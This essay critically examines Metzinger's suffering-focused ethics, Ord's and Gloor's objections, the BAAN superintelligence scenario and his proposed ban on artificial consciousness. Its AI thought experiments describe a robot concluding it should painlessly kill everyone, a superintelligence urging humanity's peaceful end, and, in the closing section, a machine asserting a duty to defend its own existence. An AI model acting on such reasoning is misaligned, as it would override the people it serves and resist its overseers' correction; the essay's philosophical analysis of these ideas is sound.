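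Vinding quotes a case from Jamie Mayerfeld that partly avoids this problem. Mayerfeld compares anaesthesia, which spares surgical patients agony, with a hypothetical drug that has no drawbacks and gives people a joy as intense as that agony. He thinks that providing the drug would be less important than providing anaesthesia. The patients and the people given the drug may have equally good lives otherwise, so concern for people whose lives go badly can't explain much of the difference. The weak point is the assumption of equal intensity, because hardly anyone has felt a joy to match the agony of being cut open awake, and readers may be picturing a milder one. Vinding concedes that it isn't obvious what equal intensity would mean here.

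Even a robust intuition would give Metzinger only limited support, because he doesn't believe there are moral facts for intuitions to get right. When the website Edge asked contributors what they had changed their minds about, Metzinger (2008), in *There are No Moral Facts*, answered that "Moral sentences have no truth-values." He argued that nothing in the physical universe makes a brain state desirable, and that people have only the moral intuitions that evolution happened to give them. Fink (2018), in *The Concept of a Bewusstseinskultur*, still describes him as rejecting moral realism, citing a book from 2014.

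On this view, the claim that frustrated preferences matter more than satisfied ones is neither true nor false, and no discovery about suffering could make it true. A person who denies moral facts can still consistently care more about suffering and invite others to do the same, which is roughly what Metzinger does when he appeals to consensus. But if a reader accepts all his facts about suffering and still cares just as much about happiness, he can't say that the reader has made a mistake about morality.

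### Evolution and the strength of pain

If moral intuitions come from evolution, evolution may also have skewed them. A fatal injury deprives an animal of all its future offspring, while a single mating produces relatively few. So pain has plausibly evolved to be stronger than pleasure, and people may mistake the greater strength of their own pains for evidence that suffering matters more. Vinding sets out this objection in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, and associates it with a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman.

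Vinding answers that equal intensity wouldn't imply equal importance, because the absence of a pleasure isn't a problem for anyone if nobody misses it. He also cites people who have compared milder pains with very intense pleasures and still give suffering priority. Finally, he uses Metzinger's concept of existence bias to argue that people who will do almost anything to stay alive have a motive for believing that happiness can make up for suffering.

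The last answer leaves the dispute unresolved, because there may be a bias on each side and there is no estimate of how large either one is. The reports are also weak evidence, since many come from people who defend the asymmetry.

The objection is particularly awkward for Metzinger because he himself explains suffering as a force that drives organisms forward. That explanation doesn't make pain any less awful, but a classical utilitarian can already allow for pains that are stronger than pleasures. So neither the urgency of human pain nor his offer of bliss in return for agony shows that suffering deserves extra weight.

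### Thresholds and the empty world

The best-known objections to negative utilitarianism concern the view in general, not Metzinger's work. Ord published his essay attacking it four years before *Suffering* and doesn't mention Metzinger. Knutsson and Vinding, who defend the view in general, cite Metzinger only as one of several counterexamples to Ord's claim that, as far as he knew, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported it.

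Ord imagines a utopia without suffering whose inhabitants are about to lose almost all their happiness, leaving muzak and potatoes as their only pleasures. On strong NU, it doesn't matter whether anyone prevents this. Vinding replies in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's “Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian”* (2022) that words like "lose" suggest disappointed people, although by assumption nobody is disappointed. He proposes starting from nothing and choosing which world to create. He finds it less clear that choosing the untroubled world of muzak and potatoes would then be wrong.

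This removes a bias, but it replaces a question about existing people with one about whom to create. Metzinger has a more direct answer, because he counts frustrated preferences. If the inhabitants want to keep their utopia and notice they are losing it, they suffer. This answer doesn't work if the change happens overnight and erases their memories.

Ord argues against lexical threshold NU by imagining a series of pains from agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If there are 100 levels, and each is at most ten times as bad as the one below, agony is at most 10⁹⁹ times as bad as a pinprick. That number is huge but finite. If some happiness can outweigh a pinprick, and the value of happiness can grow without limit, then enough happiness can outweigh agony. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of thresholds has to accept either a sudden jump somewhere in the series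 or a limit on the value of happiness.

Knutsson replies that the border needn't be sharp, just as no single hair separates bald people from people with full heads of hair. He also argues that the value of happiness could have a ceiling. If all possible happiness were worth at most a million units, it could never outweigh suffering that was two million units bad, though it could outweigh lesser suffering. This answer is coherent but has a serious drawback, since near the ceiling even billions of extra happy lives would add almost nothing.

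Ord's main argument also applies to weighted NU. Suppose everyone would accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness, with both measured by their effect on the person's own well-being. If suffering counts three times as much, the exchange scores 10 − 15 = −5, so it is wrong under weighted NU even though it benefits everybody. Knutsson answers that suffering may also be worse for the individual than happiness is good, in which case the exchange wouldn't benefit them. He adds that Ord's everyday examples, such as going to the gym or running for a bus, may not involve suffering, or may prevent more of it later.

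Metzinger's definition of suffering is too broad for him to say that going to the gym involves none. He would do better to return to his 2013 view that a later benefit to the same person can compensate for suffering. He doesn't mention compensation in the 2017 essay.

Ord also endorses Smart's objection that a strict negative utilitarian would support destroying the world, even violently. Knutsson replies that classical utilitarians face a similar charge, because their theory permits killing everyone if enough happy people take their place. This is a fair point against Ord, who is sympathetic to utilitarianism, but it doesn't answer the objection to NU. Classical utilitarianism permits the killing only if a happier population replaces the victims, while strong NU permits it even if no one does. A better reply, from the Center for Reducing Suffering's critique, is that people can combine the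 asymmetry with other values that forbid destroying the world, as Metzinger did in 2013 when he added rights.

### The same experience with different values

Sascha Fink, who had commented on drafts of *Suffering*, challenges Metzinger's wider ethics of consciousness, not the argument from urgency. Metzinger wants societies to develop a *Bewusstseinskultur*, or "consciousness culture", in which they decide which conscious states to promote and which to prevent.

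Fink sympathises with the project and supports it with an example. Suppose either of two drugs could paralyse a patient during surgery. One also prevents consciousness, while the other only prevents memories from forming. The patient would function equally well afterwards with either drug, but giving the second seems wrong, because the patient may spend the operation in pain and panic. So experiences seem to matter in themselves.

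A general policy also needs each type of experience to have roughly the same value for everyone, and Fink doubts that this is so. Some people love the taste of durian and others hate it. His most striking example is pain asymbolia, a neurological condition in which patients feel pain but don't find it unpleasant. Studies of meditation also support his doubt, since meditation can make pain less unpleasant while rarely changing its other aspects.

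Metzinger's definition of suffering fits these cases well. A patient with asymbolia doesn't want the pain to end, so the negative valence condition isn't met and the patient isn't suffering. Asymbolia even suggests that Metzinger's fourth option is possible on a small scale, since the patient still feels the sensation but doesn't wish to be rid of it.

The challenge is a bigger problem for attempts to judge from outside how much someone suffers. Knowing that a person is in pain isn't enough if their suffering depends on whether they want it to stop. Nearly everyone dislikes hunger, fear and panic, so Fink accepts strong rules about their causes. For experiences that people value differently, he thinks a society should leave the choice to individuals. That works for adults who can answer for themselves, but someone else has to guess for animals and for people who don't exist yet.

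## Two uses of the asymmetry, 2017 to 2026: a superintelligence that opposes births and a ban on conscious machines

Metzinger's best-known thought experiment grew out of a problem he raises briefly in *Suffering*. Robots will sometimes have to act faster than any human can decide for them. Metzinger imagines three autonomous cars in a roundabout that must negotiate how to limit the damage as they are about to collide with a deer and two human-driven cars. He thinks the best way to prepare for such cases is to give machines a formal set of values they can calculate with. Suppose the engineers choose negative utilitarian values, so that a robot's highest priority is to minimise involuntary suffering and the number of NSMs in all sentient beings. The robot might then conclude that it should painlessly kill everyone. He calls this the "problem of the benevolent anti-natalist robot".

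The name is misleading, since anti-natalists oppose births and this robot prepares an extermination. Metzinger asks whether engineers should stop such robots from rewriting their own values, and notes that this would also stop the robots from improving morally. The restriction wouldn't solve the problem, because the robot reaches its conclusion by applying the values it started with.

### The BAAN scenario

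Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, an essay for the website Edge, replaces the robot with a superintelligence, a system that far surpasses people in every kind of thinking. It opposes births and has no plan to kill anyone. The scenario has five premises:

1. The superintelligence is benevolent. It respects human interests and the values its makers gave it, including the value of happiness.
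2. It reasons better than people about morality as well as about facts, and its makers acknowledge this.
3. It discovers that sentient beings suffer far more often than they notice, and that their lives almost never reach a positive or even neutral balance.
4. It discovers the asymmetry between suffering and happiness, and infers that people implicitly value minimising suffering even more than maximising happiness.
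5. It knows that nobody can suffer from their own non-existence.

The superintelligence concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth. It knows that existence bias prevents people from seeing this, and it "decides to act benevolently". Metzinger doesn't specify what it does next, but he imagines it gently presenting its findings and trying to persuade people to peacefully end "the ugly biological bootstrap-phase on this planet".

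Metzinger wants to show that a superintelligence could come to oppose births out of compassion, rather than from malice or a programming error. He therefore assumes that the machine's goals don't conflict with human welfare and that its instructions aren't badly specified, the two problems behind most worries about superintelligence.

Metzinger claims only that this scenario is conceivable. He calls it a "cognitive tool", not a prediction, and assigns it no probability. He also accepts that the premise about how much creatures suffer might be false, or that people could make it false with meditation, new drugs or neurotechnology. In a variant he calls Scenario 2, the superintelligence helps people redesign their brains so that their lives have a positive balance, or guides them into a selfless state beyond pleasure and pain. He adds that wild animals would still suffer even if all 7.3 billion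 humans became "vegan Buddhas".

The animals are also a problem for the original scenario. If only people stopped having children, wild animals would keep breeding, and they can't be persuaded to stop. A superintelligence that wanted to spare all future self-conscious beings would have to sterilise or change animals, which is much more forceful than giving advice.

The German version, *Die mitfühlende Superintelligenz, die Böses schafft* (Metzinger 2017), suggests that BAAN could solve the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no signs of other civilisations if the universe probably contains many. Perhaps they built compassionate machines and died out peacefully. That would explain why we see no civilisations, but not why we see no machines, which would have a reason to look for suffering on other planets. Metzinger does say that a fully rational superintelligence would have no difficulty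 ending its own existence, but it would need to think its work was done.

### What the conclusion depends on

The argument against births depends mostly on the premise that almost every life contains more suffering than happiness. If that is true, a classical utilitarian also has a reason to oppose births, and the asymmetry is unnecessary. Under strong NU the balance is irrelevant, because happiness does not count.

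Under the asymmetry, suffering counts for more than happiness, so a life that contains more happiness than suffering can still have a negative balance. It therefore matters whether the superintelligence finds a negative balance before or after it gives suffering extra weight.

Metzinger doesn't say whether the balance of good and bad feelings is negative before suffering is given extra weight or only afterward, but he cites Contestabile's "negative welfare hypothesis", the idea that no world has positive total welfare. Metzinger suggests that people without existence bias would give suffering much more weight than surveys do, and says the superintelligence has discovered this. On that reading, the extra weight makes the balance negative, so the asymmetry can't also be a separate reason against births. If the balance is meant to be negative before weighting, he needs better evidence than the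 mood surveys, since people in the largest ones reported more good feelings than bad.

Metzinger also infers more from the premise about non-existence than it supports. People who never exist don't suffer from not existing, but they don't benefit from it either, and it is hard to see how they could have a "best interest". He could make the more modest claim that it is bad to create someone whose life will be bad. This would be enough for his conclusion if nearly all lives are bad, but it gives no reason against creating people whose lives will be good.

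### Gloor's reply

Metzinger presents the superintelligence as a moral authority but still denies that there are moral facts for it to discover. He describes it as looking for the most consistent version of what people already value and for what is in their own best interest.

Gloor sees many reasons to put suffering first and finds merit in the idea of existence bias, but objects in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment* that this task has no single right answer. Before anyone can build a machine to work out human ethics, they have to decide what they mean by "ethics", and people may mean different things or nothing precise. A machine that learns people's values from their choices will conclude that they value living, because nearly everyone chooses to go on living, and it can never find that they are biased. The machine could instead work out what people would want if they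 were better informed and more consistent, but its answer would then depend on which of many ways its makers choose for settling conflicts within a person.

According to Gloor, BAAN can happen only if the makers allow the machine to adopt a view that most people vehemently reject. Gloor doesn't think it's obvious that they should forbid this, since earlier generations had moral blind spots and ours probably does too. But the makers would have to decide in advance whether the machine may conclude that the wish to go on existing is a bias or must treat that wish as beyond question.

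If Gloor is right, the machine's intelligence adds very little support to anti-natalism. Metzinger can reply that he claimed only that the scenario is conceivable, which Gloor accepts on certain conditions. But we can also conceive of a superintelligence whose makers gave it a different recipe and which urged people to have as many children as possible.

Gloor also objects that the scenario considers only how people feel and ignores their life goals and what gives their lives meaning. Metzinger would presumably classify many such goals as narrative self-deception. That reply applies to someone who wrongly thinks that writing a novel is making them happy, but not to someone who knows that it makes them miserable and wants to finish it anyway.

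Gloor would rather aim for a future with very broad support, comparatively little suffering, and safeguards against catastrophic failure. The need for broad support probably rules out universal anti-natalism. It also means tolerating some suffering that people want, such as a rock climber's fear of falling. Gloor thinks Scenario 2 could qualify, but Metzinger thinks humanity would probably go to war over that as well. They may have different futures in mind. Gloor describes flourishing descendants living in what people with many different values would recognise as something like a utopia. Metzinger's version includes the loss of the self, which many people would fight.

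### The ban until 2050

Metzinger had called for a moratorium on artificial consciousness for years before he repeated the call in the BAAN essay. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021) he formally demands a global ban until 2050 on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or "indirectly and knowingly risks" it. Regulators could lift the ban early or extend it as knowledge improves.

Metzinger wants to prevent what he calls an "explosion of negative phenomenology", meaning a vast increase in suffering, this time in machines. He thinks that evolution already caused one such explosion in animals. About 108 billion humans have lived so far, and conscious machines might eventually far outnumber them, especially if software agents can multiply. At most a few million researchers, regulators and others would be directly responsible for how those machines felt. His general argument has three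 steps:

1. Nobody should risk increasing the overall amount of suffering in the universe without very good reasons, least of all when the increase could be dramatic and irrevocable.
2. The increase from artificial suffering could be both.
3. Anyone who wants to prevent it should also want to reduce our ignorance about consciousness and suffering.

The last step supports research but not a ban. To justify the ban, Metzinger also claims that the risk is incalculable, because nobody has a good theory of consciousness or suffering, and that taking incalculable risks of this size is unethical.

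The argument relies on the priority of suffering in its first step, which doesn't mention happiness. Metzinger states this priority as an assumption on the previous page. As in 2013, he leaves open whether a machine's happiness could be a good enough reason to create the machine.

The ban's scope is also unclear. If nobody can tell which systems are conscious, almost any developer can deny knowingly risking consciousness. A ban on every system that might be conscious could cover a great deal of ordinary AI research. It isn't obvious who would enforce the ban, either. Metzinger served on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020, and he reports that the group deliberately removed artificial suffering, superintelligence and artificial moral agents from its final documents, mainly because of industry lobbyists. He concludes that political institutions can't handle such problems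 and that most of the responsibility falls on researchers, which fits poorly with his demand for a global ban.

### Does the ban need the asymmetry?

As a made-up example, suppose an artificial life would be either entirely happy, worth +100, or entirely miserable, worth −100. Let *p* be the chance that it is miserable, and let suffering count *w* times as much as happiness. The expected value of creating the life is then 100(1 − *p*) − 100*wp*, which is negative whenever *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *w*).

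| How suffering counts | Opposes creation if the chance of misery is above | Expected value at a 30% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equally with happiness | 50% | 70 − 30 = +40 |
| Four times as much | 20% | 70 − 120 = −50 |
| Nothing else counts (strong NU) | 0% | −30 |

So at a 30% chance of misery, whether to oppose creating the machines depends on whether one accepts the asymmetry. But a classical utilitarian who expected machine misery to be four times as intense as machine happiness would also oppose creating them if the chance of misery were above 20%.

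Another argument for waiting has little to do with the asymmetry. Suppose that by 2050 researchers could find out whether these lives would be happy or miserable. If happiness and suffering count equally, creating one now is worth +40. Waiting, and then creating it only if it would be happy, is worth 70% of 100, or +70, minus any loss from the delay. If that loss is less than 30, even a classical utilitarian should wait. This seems to be the best argument for a temporary ban, and Metzinger comes close to it when he stresses that the harm could be irrevocable.

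The ban works only if people learn something in the meantime. Metzinger warns of a "diabolic dialectic", in which the research needed to prevent artificial suffering produces the first case of it. He also credits Vinding with the warning that malevolent people could use a better understanding of suffering to cause more of it.

The asymmetry matters more in deciding what to do after the ban. If researchers found that conscious machines would be mostly happy, classical utilitarians would want to create them, but supporters of strong negative utilitarianism would still object unless the machines prevented more suffering elsewhere than they experienced.

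For a classical utilitarian, the ban itself could also be very bad. If conscious machines could outnumber all the humans who have ever lived, and most of them would be happy, the ban would prevent an enormous amount of happiness. Metzinger could give Vinding's answer that nobody misses this happiness, but that will convince only people who already give suffering priority.

The makers' motives make this loss less likely in practice. Edelman argues in *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* that the main, if rarely stated, goal of AI engineers is to create a tool for people to use, not a companion and peer. A company that wants a good tool has no particular reason to make the tool happy. Metzinger adds that the company may have a reason to make it suffer, if suffering turns out to motivate learning efficiently.

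### Human births and the charge of a category error

Draper (2024) ends a review of a paper on the moratorium by remarking that Metzinger's argument "would also require a massive decrease in the human population!" This is an overstatement, because an argument against creating new beings doesn't require removing existing ones. But having a child also risks increasing the amount of suffering in the universe, so parents would need very good reasons too.

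Metzinger could reply that people know roughly what human lives are like, so the risk of having a child isn't incalculable. But he assumes in the same 2021 paper that almost all humans suffer more than they enjoy over their lives. If so, a bad outcome is nearly certain for a child, and the case against having children is stronger than the case against building machines, which might turn out to be happy. He could drop the assumption, or say that the wish for children is a very good reason to have them, as his 2013 chapter partly suggests. Otherwise the 2021 argument leads to the conclusion that he presented in 2017 as a thought experiment.

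In *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024), Krzanowski accuses Metzinger of a category error, like saying that the number two is blue. In Krzanowski's reading, Metzinger holds that every conscious system suffers, and so transfers a property of living creatures to imaginary machines and then to real ones, though nobody has built any. Krzanowski considers this acceptable as philosophical speculation but not as grounds for a worldwide ban.

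This misreads the argument. Metzinger says that we can easily conceive of self-conscious beings who don't suffer, and that there may still be no conscious machines centuries from now. He claims only that some machines might meet his four conditions. Reasoning about things that don't exist yet is also not a category error, since engineers can ask whether a planned bridge would collapse.

Krzanowski's request for evidence is a stronger objection. Nobody knows whether a machine can be conscious, whereas an engineer knows a lot about steel. Metzinger treats this ignorance as a reason for caution. But a risk that can't be calculated might be tiny, and a ban has drawbacks, so he needs a reason to think the chance is large enough to matter. In the published version of the paper, Krzanowski still agrees with the proposal as a general warning against uncontrolled AI development.

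### Conscious machines that don't suffer

Much of the case for the ban would disappear if engineers could build conscious machines that couldn't suffer. In 2020, Aman Agarwal and Shimon Edelman proposed two ways of doing this. One was the opaque self-model, which needs extra computation. The other was to change what the machine identifies with. Some meditators report a bare awareness without any sense of self, which researchers call minimal phenomenal experience. A machine that identified only with such awareness could still detect and avoid damage, but these processes would run in the background, as breathing and heartbeat do in people. It wouldn't suffer, for the same reason that people wouldn't under the sixth option in *Suffering*.

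Metzinger welcomes the idea, quoting the proposal at length and saying that such designs "may be a viable path for ethics by design". He also points to evidence that people can be aware without a sense of self while their bodies keep regulating themselves. He still supports the ban, which is reasonable because the design's safety depends on his theory of suffering being right. If a creature can suffer without a self-model, the machine might suffer too. Testing the design would also mean building a conscious machine, which the ban forbids.

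The proposal conflicts with a thought experiment in Metzinger's *Suffering* (2017). He asks the reader to imagine serving on a committee that decides which experiences the first conscious machines may have. He assumes that a machine must suffer to motivate itself and become truly intelligent, so some NSMs are inevitable. He expects that many people who accept human births would then favour "antinatalism for self-conscious machines". If Agarwal and Edelman are right, that assumption is wrong, and the committee could approve machines that have no NSMs.

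The 2021 paper ends by considering machines that suffer and can reason about their suffering. Metzinger speculates that such machines might develop empathy, then moral views, and finally a sense of their own dignity. He imagines one announcing that it has absolute worth, that people who don't respect it are not part of its moral community, and that it has a duty to defend its own existence. Such a machine would be dangerous whether or not its claims were true.

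This machine is almost the opposite of the one in BAAN, which would switch itself off if it saw no good reason to continue. Metzinger expects a rational machine could be free of existence bias, yet the 2021 machine arrives at much the same drive to keep existing by reasoning from its own dignity. So even on his own account, a strong wish to exist needn't come from evolution.
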